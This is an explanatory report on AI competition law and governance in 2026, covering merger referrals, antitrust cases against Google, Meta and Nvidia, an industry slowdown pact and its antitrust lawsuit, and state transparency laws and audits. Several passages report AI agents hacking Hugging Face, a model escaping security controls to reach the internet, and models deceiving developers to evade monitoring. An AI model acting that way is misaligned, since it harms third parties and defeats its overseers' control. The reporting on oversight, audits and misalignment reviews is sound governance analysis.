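The Commission has reviewed a smaller Nvidia purchase that fell below its thresholds, and Nvidia is challenging the Commission's right to do so. In 2024, Nvidia agreed to pay about $700 million for Run:ai, an Israeli start-up whose software helps companies get more work out of their AI chips. The deal was also too small for automatic review in Italy, but the Italian authority can "call in" a deal below the threshold if it sees a risk to competition. It called in the Run:ai deal and then referred it to the Commission under Article 22 of the EU's merger rules.

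The Commission had encouraged countries to refer deals that they had no power to review. In September 2024, in a case about the biotechnology company Illumina, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Commission could not encourage or accept such referrals. Seven countries then withdrew their requests for the Commission to examine Microsoft's deal with Inflection. Run:ai was the first referral the Commission accepted after that judgment, according to Weil's *Catch me if you can*, and it was possible only because Italy had its own power to review the deal.

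The Commission approved the purchase without conditions in December 2024, but Nvidia still sued the following month. According to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Action brought on 10 January 2025* (2025), Nvidia argues that Italy's power to call in deals is loosely defined and discretionary, so the Commission violated legal certainty and equal treatment by accepting the referral. It also argues that Italy made its request too late. Norton Rose Fulbright, in *Nvidia/Run:AI referral*, sees some force in the argument about certainty, because a company can't know "quickly and easily" whether an authority will call in its deal. Boyce (2026) reported in *Nvidia quizzed by EU judges on why it didn’t appeal Italian call-in* that judges at a March 2026 hearing asked why Nvidia had not challenged Italy's decision in the Italian courts.

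The EU's General Court is due to rule on 16 December 2026. The judgment won't undo the purchase of Run:ai, but it could affect whether the Commission can review the Hugging Face deal. MLex reports that nine EU countries have call-in powers and another 12 are due to get them. If Nvidia loses, any country that can call in the deal could refer it to the Commission. The Commission could lose that route if Nvidia wins.

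National authorities would still have other options. Germany and Austria can review some deals based on their price, regardless of the target's sales, and under a 2023 judgment authorities can challenge a dominant company's completed purchase as an abuse of its position. But several national reviews might reach different conclusions, and separating two companies is much harder than stopping them from merging.

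### Tying, self-preferencing and the Google search case

Tying means that a company makes customers take a second product to get the one they want. Self-preferencing means that a company treats its own product better than a rival's, for example by ranking it higher. Both are most harmful when the company controls something customers can't easily do without.

The Commission fined Google in 2018 partly for requiring phone makers that wanted its app store to install its search app and browser too. The EU's top court rejected Google's final appeal in July 2026, as Law360's *EU Top Court Upholds €4.1B Google Android Fine* reported. OpenAI published its first GPT model a month before the fine, so the appeals lasted for almost the whole history of the technology behind ChatGPT.

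Politics can also delay a case. In May 2026 civil society groups protested after a German newspaper reported that the Commission had put off fining Google for self-preferencing in search. In their letter, published by Check My Ads (2026), the groups acknowledged that the report was unconfirmed.

The most important US ruling so far also concerns Google. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally protected its monopoly in search, largely by paying Apple and others to make its search engine the default. His remedies, chosen in September 2025, bar Google from signing exclusive contracts to distribute either its search engine or its AI app, Gemini. Google can still pay a phone maker for a prominent place on its phones, but not to keep ChatGPT off them.

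Mehta also ordered Google to give qualified competitors parts of its search index and some data about how people use search. This could help AI developers, because chatbots look up recent facts on the web. An OpenAI executive had testified that in 2024 Google turned down a request for access to its search technology.

The judge refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He reasoned that Google had not used Chrome to impose the illegal restrictions, and that AI was already changing how people look for information. The Justice Department had earlier dropped its demand that Google sell its AI investments, which include its stake in Anthropic. Both sides appealed in early 2026.

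Investigations of chip companies may also lead to cases about tying. France's competition authority said in July 2026 that its long investigation of Nvidia was almost complete (Stanciuc, 2026, *France’s antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*). Bologa writes that the FTC is reportedly investigating Arm, which licenses designs to chipmakers and also competes with them in data-centre chips.

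### Opening WhatsApp to rival assistants

The clearest European test of competition law in AI involves Meta's messaging service, WhatsApp. People could once use WhatsApp to talk to ChatGPT, Perplexity or smaller assistants such as Luzia and Poke (European Commission, 2026). In October 2025 Meta announced that it would ban every general-purpose assistant except its own, and the ban took effect on 15 January 2026. After the Commission objected, Meta let rivals back in for a fee in March, according to Steptoe's *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants*. The Commission thought the fee had the same effect as the ban.

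On 9 June, less than five months after the ban began, the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access while the investigation continues. The Commission can issue such an order, called an interim measure, when a company appears to be breaking the law and waiting for a final decision could do irreparable harm. Chan (2026), in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, writes that the order lasts until June 2029 or the end of the investigation, and that Meta could face fines of up to 10 percent of its annual revenue if it disobeys.

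Meta said it would appeal, complaining that OpenAI and some of the world's largest companies would get free use of a service that many European businesses pay for. The complaint is reasonable in OpenAI's case, since ChatGPT gained hundreds of millions of users without much help from WhatsApp, but Luzia and Poke probably have fewer other ways to reach people. In its full decision, published in October, the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals didn't need WhatsApp and that technical strain justified keeping them out, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

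### Duties to interoperate and let customers switch

Lawmakers can also impose such duties before a company misbehaves. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) does this for "gatekeepers", the largest companies that stand between businesses and their customers. *Is the DMA ready for agentic AI* explains how the law would apply to AI assistants on phones. A gatekeeper that controls a phone's operating system must let users uninstall its assistant unless the phone can't work without it. It must also give rival assistants the same access to the phone's features that its own assistant has. In some cases it must show users a screen for choosing an assistant.

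The DMA covers cloud computing but not AI models as such. From 12 January 2027, another EU law, the Data Act, will generally ban cloud companies from charging customers for moving to another provider. This should make it cheaper for a developer to leave a cloud company that competes with it, although the developer may still have to rewrite software written for one company's chips. Gahntz recommends interoperability rules and easier cloud switching because they would help in nearly all of his four possible futures for the AI market.

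*AI Neutrality* (2026) proposes a similar duty for models, based on net neutrality, the principle that an internet provider should treat all websites alike. Under a neutrality rule, a company such as OpenAI couldn't give some application makers better terms than others to suit its own interests. Brookings cites research that closed models get about 80 percent of usage and 96 percent of revenue, even though open models are often cheaper. It attributes this partly to the cost of switching.

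A neutrality rule would need an exception for safety. Without one, it might have forced Anthropic to offer Claude Mythos Preview to everyone or nobody, instead of to selected partners. But if companies could decide what counted as a safety reason, they could use the exception to exclude competitors.

### Structural separation

Structural separation forces a company to sell a business, or bars it from entering one. It removes the company's motive to shut out rivals, so officials don't have to keep checking how it treats them. A cloud company that trained no models would have little reason to give a model developer poor service. Narechania and Sitaraman, who consider AI a natural monopoly, have proposed separating layers of the AI stack.

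American judges have been reluctant to go this far with technology companies. A year after Mehta let Google keep Chrome, another US court let it keep its advertising exchange, which matches websites with advertisers. *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Commission, which had fined Google €2.95 billion for the same conduct, thought only selling part of the business would solve the problem. If judges won't break up a company after finding that it acted illegally, they are unlikely to separate cloud computing from AI based on what a company might do, so legislators would probably have to require the separation.

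The table sorts the main measures by their status in early December 2026.

| Tool | Ordered or already law | Under investigation or in court | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merger review | Run:ai purchase cleared without conditions | US inquiries into the Hugging Face and Groq deals; Nvidia's Run:ai case | An EU investigation of the Hugging Face deal |
| Bans on tying, exclusivity and self-preferencing | Android fine; ban on exclusive deals for Gemini | US and French investigations of Nvidia; FTC investigation of Arm | Neutrality rules for AI models |
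| Interoperability and switching | Temporary access to WhatsApp; sharing of Google search data; DMA and Data Act duties | The full WhatsApp case | Wider interoperability rules |
| Structural separation | None for AI | None for AI | Separating cloud companies from model developers |

### Personal agents as the next gatekeepers

A personal agent is an AI system that acts for someone across many services, for example by shopping, booking travel and answering messages. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, argues that a few companies could use such agents to control much of daily life. George Colville summarises its report in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (2026).

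The argument begins with products that people already use. Google can connect its agent to 29 of its own products, including Android, Gmail and Maps, and Microsoft can do the same with 18, a reach that a rival can't match. As an agent learns about its user, switching to another becomes harder. Shops and airlines then have to go through the agent to reach customers, so its owner can charge them commissions or favour those that pay. The owner could also use what it knows about each person to help set individual prices. Colville expects political power to follow, because the same company could choose what news people see and control their access to essential services.

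France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, has found some support for this. Its *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* reports that AI agents are becoming platforms through which people use other services without leaving the agent. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together had more than 84 percent of the world market in May 2026. Even if they split that share equally, the HHI would be at least 3 × 28², or about 2,350, well above the US threshold for a highly concentrated market.

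But OpenAI and Anthropic have succeeded so far without owning a popular phone system, email service or online shop. The French figure also covers ordinary chatbots, and agents that complete purchases were not yet available in France when the authority issued its opinion.

AI agents could weaken today's gatekeepers. If an agent compared every shop's prices, its user would depend less on Amazon's search results. For this to happen, the agent must work for the user, and the user must be able to replace it. A right to move an agent's memory to a competitor would help, as would a ban on secret payments from sellers. Such rules would be easier to introduce now than after people had relied on one agent for years.

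### The case against intervening

Critics of intervention argue that AI changes too quickly for competition law, because a remedy may take years to arrive and address a problem that no longer exists. In November 2025 a US judge rejected the FTC's attempt to undo Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, finding that Meta now faced competition from TikTok and YouTube. ICLE's *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries* warns that the DMA could soon be out of date because its designers did not have AI in mind, but accepts that concerns about established platforms remain important.

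This argument is stronger for models than for chips. The leading model changes every few months, but ASML and TSMC have kept their positions for years. Speed can also be a reason to act sooner. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, defended the WhatsApp order by arguing that rivals might have to leave the market before an ordinary case ended.

Officials may also end up protecting weak companies instead of competition. A rule that gives every assistant free access to WhatsApp helps a bad assistant as much as a good one, and Meta may invest less in a service that it has to share. Strict merger review could also hurt start-ups, because investors fund them partly in the hope of selling them to a larger company. Hugging Face's investors would lose a $12.9 billion sale if officials blocked the deal. They might find another buyer, but few companies could pay that much.

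The objection most specific to AI is that more competition could make the race more dangerous, as it does in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors. Splitting one frontier developer into two would have that effect if both could stay at the frontier.

Most of the measures in the table would not create another frontier developer. Stopping Nvidia from favouring its own chips on Hugging Face would affect competition between chipmakers, and forcing a cloud company to sell its AI laboratory would leave the number of laboratories unchanged. The sale could affect safety, because a laboratory without a rich parent company might hurry to earn revenue. Cheaper computing power could also let more developers compete. No one has measured how large either effect would be.

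Ribera takes the opposite view, that competition reduces AI's risks, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. Customers can leave a careless company only if they have somewhere else to go. Competition probably does reduce risks that customers can see, but it is less likely to reduce risks that fall on everyone else. Rivals may need to slow down together to address those. A senior US official said at the same event that enforcers needed to hear more about plans to cooperate on safety before deciding whether such plans were a problem.

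## The 2026 attempt by rival companies to slow down together

On 12 September 2026, the heads of four competing AI companies publicly said that the industry should slow down. A merger would also reduce racing, but it would concentrate power further. The events of that autumn therefore test whether separate companies can slow down without strengthening their hold on the market.

### Amodei's three steps

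Dario Amodei started the attempt with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He writes that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how AI might deceive people or attack computers. He changed his mind because AI had been advancing much faster since the summer by helping to build its successors, and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

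Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators employee-level access, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what its rivals did. Companies in democracies would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments, chiefly China's. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists the levels of international agreement he described. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require tests before release, and the hardest would set a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Amodei compared that limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side with a deterrent.

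The second step may achieve little without the third. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. But he warns that Chinese projects will pull ahead if democracies slow down by more than their lead (quoted in Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). In early December, the best Chinese open-weight model was only about three months behind the best public model. Even if unreleased models make the real lead somewhat longer, American companies acting alone probably could not gain the extra year or two he wants.

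### Nine hours of endorsements and a disputed waiver

Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared. Sam Altman agreed early that afternoon and promised to admit outside evaluators too. That evening, Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed work. In the replies Berkowitz quotes, no one names a speed, a date or a model that their company would hold back.

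Rivals that agree to limit what they develop may break competition law. Amodei therefore wanted the US government to mediate the companies' talks, or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Newsday's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Two days after the essay, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation. The next day his policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, as Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*.

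The companies may have wanted more than Amodei's essay suggests. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, which goes further than a waiver for conversations. The administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning protecting a market from newcomers. Andrew Ferguson of the FTC also doubted the companies' sincerity because they were asking for more regulation and for relief from antitrust law at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The two requests are compatible, since legislation can take years and a waiver could let companies act in the meantime. But if the companies got the exemption without the regulation, they would be free to coordinate and have no new duties.

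### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent everyone in the United States who pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini. They claim that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have forced them to, and that this made subscriptions worth less. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake.

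The plaintiffs are suing under section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. They want the court to stop the alleged agreement and award triple damages. If a slowdown cut the value of a $20 monthly subscription by 10 percent for three months, each subscriber would have lost $6 and could collect $18.

An agreement under section 1 doesn't need a signed contract, but the companies must have committed to a common plan. Rivals that watch one another and independently decide to do the same thing have not made an agreement. Since a 2007 Supreme Court decision, plaintiffs have had to state facts that point to an agreement, not just to similar behaviour.

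Stan reports that the plaintiffs have no leaked emails or inside witnesses. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance, and describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They also argue that asking for a waiver showed the companies knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without one showed intent. If courts accepted that reasoning, companies would learn not to ask for waivers. Lehane's statement looks more damaging than the essay because it confirms private work between rivals, although working together on safety is not the same as agreeing to slow down.

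Public statements can support such a case. In 2016 a federal judge let travellers pursue a claim that the four largest US airlines had agreed to limit the number of seats, partly because executives had publicly discussed "capacity discipline". The AI subscribers' claim would be harder to prove, because airline seats can be counted, while the subscribers would have to show that a deal delayed a model or made it worse.

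The companies could answer that they endorsed a goal but each made its own decisions. They could also rely on their right to lobby the government together, even for rules that would hurt competitors. The lobbying defence would cover only part of the dispute, because the plaintiffs say they don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

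A defence based on safety itself would be harder. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs their harm to competition against their benefits to it. A society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but in 1978 the Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was dangerous. AI companies would therefore struggle to defend a pact by arguing that racing makes AI unsafe, even if it does. They would have a better chance if they could show that shared tests made their products more reliable and customers more willing to buy them.

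Defendants in federal cases often get 60 days to respond to a complaint. The judge would then usually decide whether to dismiss the case, so even that first ruling is unlikely before 2027.

### Whether a pact would entrench the leaders

Critics including Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI developer Cohere, object that a pact would entrench the largest companies. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, describes their concern that smaller rivals would lose out. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning it and asks whether the industry should police itself. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. The lead lawyer in the Buist case says AI could escape human control if private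 agreements between profit-seeking companies govern its safety.

A pact could let the four leading companies keep their customers and spend less on training, because they would no longer be trying to overtake one another. They might also write standards that suit their own methods or that small developers can't afford to meet, and talks about release dates could turn into talks about prices. Amodei gives the critics some support when he writes in his essay that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

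The best reply is that leaders who slow down let others catch up. Suppose a follower is 93 days of progress behind, and the leaders stop making progress for 30 days while the follower keeps improving at their old pace. The gap shrinks to 63 days. If a law makes everyone pause for those 30 days, the gap stays at 93. A voluntary pact among the leaders could therefore shrink their lead, while a rule for everyone could preserve it.

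A rule that applied only to the most capable models would avoid part of this problem. Followers could advance freely until they reached the threshold, but would then have to pay for safeguards that the leaders already had. If only the four companies wrote the standards, Cohere would also have no say in rules it might later have to follow.

Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman warned against concentrating AI power among a few entities while supporting shared standards. That warning is a reason to hold OpenAI to an open process, but it doesn't show that a pact would have one.

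### Lawful ways to coordinate

A company can always slow down alone, as long as its decision doesn't depend on a rival's promise. But it then bears all the losses from slowing down, which is why developers in the race models may keep racing even if they want restraint.

The law also leaves some room for joint work. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more options than the dispute over the waiver suggests. They could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department would currently challenge a plan. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance of this kind. One warned that industries have a long history of using safety to justify standards that hurt competition. A review letter would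 not protect the companies from private lawsuits such as Buist.

The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection. It lets officials sponsor and supervise a voluntary agreement among rivals, who then have a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power during the COVID-19 pandemic to let companies coordinate medical supplies. An administration that talks of "moat-digging" seems unlikely to use the Act for a slowdown.

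Congress could pass an antitrust exemption instead. In July, Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff backed a bill to let AI companies share information about threats. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill. But an exemption for sharing threat information would probably not cover a slowdown, because warning a rival about an attack is different from agreeing to delay a model.

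An American antitrust exemption would not protect the companies in Europe. The EU stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, as Constantin (2026) explains in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. Companies have to judge for themselves whether their cooperation is legal, and they can be fined heavily if they are wrong. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

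| Method | Who slows down | Antitrust protection | Effect on the leaders' power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral commitment | One company | Not needed if it decides alone | Rivals may overtake it |
| Supervised talks | Companies that take part | Varies with the law used | Leaders may shape the standards, but officials can watch |
| Statutory exemption | Companies in the agreement | Potentially strong in the US, none in the EU | Greatest risk of a cartel if the exemption is broad |
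| Rules binding on all | Every developer the law covers | Not needed to obey the law | May preserve the leaders' position or burden smaller firms |

Of these options, binding rules are the most promising way to slow every company without letting rivals collude. But they take a long time to pass, and the leading companies will lobby over every threshold.

### Did anyone slow down?

David Sacks had challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". On 30 November Anthropic partly accepted the challenge. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company had delayed pre-training its next model until at least January. It will also try waiting 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to help improve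 future ones. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay.

The 14-day wait is short. If a company trains such a model every 120 days and the wait delays the next one by the full 14 days, progress would slow by about 10 percent. A company improving at twice its old speed would still improve at about 1.8 times that speed. The real effect could be smaller, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait.

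Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) also outlines a law that would require risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators, limits on the speed of AI self-improvement and slower development at the frontier. Lotz reports that Amodei wants states to be free to set stricter rules in most areas. That is a change from the bill Anthropic circulated in October, which would have overridden some state laws.

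OpenAI published its own proposals the same day in *People must remain in control of the future*, which describes competition as a protection against concentrated power. OpenAI wants limits on how far superintelligence can exceed human intelligence, and proof of adequate safeguards before AI passes each new threshold of capability. Downes (2026) calls both ideas a fancy way of saying there are no limits. He is too dismissive of the proof requirement, which could stop a model if someone other than its developer judged the safeguards.

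OpenAI had also delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of them got around security controls and reached the internet. Fortune described this as the company's second pause. Both pauses followed security failures, so they are evidence that OpenAI will pause after an accident, but not that the September endorsements changed its pace. Lotz mentions no delay at Google or SpaceXAI.

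No public measurement yet shows a slowdown. METR's study at Anthropic, which ended on 29 October, found that progress was about twice as fast as before. Claude Fable 5.2 also scores higher than the model Anthropic was selling at the start of September. But developers probably did much of the work on this autumn's models before Amodei's essay, so neither result is strong evidence about decisions made afterwards. The January delay should be visible in the 2027 models, but outsiders would need Anthropic's original schedule to know how much time the company had given up.

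## Transparency, audits and public oversight

The mildest rules let AI companies release any model as long as they publish how they handle its risks. Stricter rules let outsiders inspect a company's work or let officials stop a release. Governments can also build their own AI systems or buy part of an AI company. In the United States, the binding rules so far come from individual states. As of early November 2026, Congress had passed no law with general rules for private AI systems, as 張 reports in *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (2026), a Chinese-language news story.

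### Disclosure laws in three states and the European Union

California's SB 53 covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model. They must all publish basic facts about a new model when they release it. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework, which explains how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what it will do about the danger. The company writes the framework itself, but the state attorney general can fine it for breaking its own rules. The company must also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. Employees who report dangers can sue a company that punishes them, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*.

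New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 copy most of this. The table takes its comparison of the three state laws from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) and adds the EU AI Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models.

| Law | In force | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Yearly outside audit | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
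| California SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days | No | $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | No | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 for registration, January 2028 for frameworks and audits | 72 hours | Yes | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Without undue delay | No | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

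The EU's strictest duties apply to models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, regardless of the developer's revenue. Developers must test their models, reduce the risks they find and protect the models from theft. The European Commission enforces these duties and can demand documents or test a model itself. As a last resort, it can order a company to take the model off the market, a power the American state laws don't give any state.

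The fines differ even more. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $7.6 million an hour, so the company would take in enough to cover New York's largest fine in about 24 minutes. If revenue stayed at that rate for a year, the EU could fine the company up to about $2 billion. A small fine won't make a profitable release unprofitable, though it can still hurt a company that depends on its reputation for safety.

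AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls compulsory transparency the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Under this approach, companies design the safeguards and governments check them. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) presents the approach as a way around the evidence dilemma, since what companies disclose now can inform later rules.

### How the laws have worked so far

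The first serious test of California's SB 53 came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The state concluded that the attack didn't meet the law's threshold for a report, as Pho explains in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). A loss of control meets that threshold only if it causes death or injury, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Other damage meets it if it results from a catastrophic risk, which the state laws define as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property.

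New York's definitions are much the same. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, even if nobody gets hurt. But the deception counts only if it happens outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. A similar break-in could therefore go unreported in New York too.

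High thresholds keep a small office from being overwhelmed by trivial reports. But a break-in that kills nobody is among the least harmful incidents officials will get to learn from. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks California's governor should have signed his stricter 2024 bill instead of vetoing it. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but a month after the attack it asked the state to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

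California's attorney general took another approach in November 2026 and sued OpenAI under the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and that OpenAI missed or ignored warning signs in the weeks before. OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. No court has ruled on the allegations. If the state wins, it will have used old laws against conduct that the new one missed, but only after the damage was done and after a long case.

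OpenAI may also have broken SB 53. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claims that the company released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). A law that punishes companies for breaking their own frameworks gives them an incentive to promise less.

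New York is still hiring staff to oversee AI developers. In September, Governor Kathy Hochul announced the first full-time employee of the state's AI oversight office, as Spangler reports in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). In November, the attorney general created a separate enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A new research centre at Binghamton University will test advanced AI systems independently. It has $55 million in funding, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), and the state plans to bring in more than 80 researchers. Large developers will pay the oversight office's running costs, so it won't depend entirely on the state budget.

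The public will see little of what these offices learn. New York exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risks from freedom-of-information requests, and its first anonymised overview isn't due until 2028. The California Legislature's *CA SB53* has a similar exemption. Confidentiality may make companies more candid and keeps useful details from attackers, but customers and voters have to trust the officials who read the reports.

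### What companies choose to publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures how much developers disclose. Its 2025 edition scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, with one point for each item a company made public. The average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. The best-known frontier developers scored in the middle. Companies were most secretive about their training data, computing power, and how people use their models after release.

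The fall is partly due to changes in method, as the researchers added new indicators for 2025 and scored several companies, including xAI and DeepSeek, for the first time. A high score does not prove that a company's models are safe, since a company could describe a dangerous model in great detail.

The state laws focus on catastrophic risks, so they will probably not raise these scores much. They don't require a company to reveal what data it trained on, how many people depend on its chatbot or which customers got early access. They may prevent some harm, because a company that has to publish its tests has more reason to run them. They do little about the concentration of power, apart from helping officials learn about models that companies keep to themselves.

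### Outside auditors and the White House accord

Illinois is the first state to require an outside check on what AI companies say about themselves, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. From 2028, every large developer must hire an independent auditor each year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can read unredacted documents, although the company may forbid copying or note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

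The auditor checks whether the company has obeyed the law, which mostly means whether it has kept its own promises. A company with a weak framework could pass easily. Companies also choose and pay their own auditors, so a lenient auditor may win more business. The state could avoid this by assigning auditors itself and billing the companies.

Qualified auditors will be hard to find. Latham & Watkins warns that financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, and that AI researchers may lack audit experience or independence. AI companies also compete for the same people. One contributor to the *Trust but Verify* report has since joined Anthropic, and one adviser has joined OpenAI.

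The federal government has relied on promises. On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president and Elon Musk for xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and stop it from breaking into other systems.
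2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any faults.
3. An external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

Companies face no penalty for ignoring the accord on AI development. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that President Trump called it "morally binding". Some companies were already doing part of what it calls for. A government task force oversees the accord. According to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force, and its members include the vice president and the treasury secretary.

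The accord had no deadlines until December. The six companies have now agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 January 2027, they should have minimum standards in place and aim to hold a board committee meeting. Nobody has set a date for the auditors to finish, so a company could meet every deadline without a completed audit.

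The board committees might be the most useful part. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, some people at OpenAI saw the danger, but executives didn't listen to them. A committee could help if staff can reach it directly and its members don't owe their seats to the chief executive.

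The accord could also strengthen the companies that signed it. They will meet regularly to write safety standards, with no formal role for smaller developers. Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign, and neither did any Chinese company, so the accord leaves out some of the rivals that might gain from ignoring it.

### Evaluators who work inside a company

An embedded evaluator comes from an outside organisation but works inside the company, with access close to an employee's. An auditor who reads only what the company hands over may miss things that an embedded evaluator learns from talking to staff or reading records of what the models did. Amodei and Altman both promised this kind of access in September.

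METR's work at Anthropic shows what such access can add. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that, as of July, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing unintended aims was low. On 20 October, METR published an assessment, *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but it based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to do such damage, and gave less credit to the company's safeguards and training.

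That makes the conclusion much less reassuring. If limited ability keeps the risk low, the risk will rise as the models improve, and METR later estimated that they were improving about twice as fast as before. METR also called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

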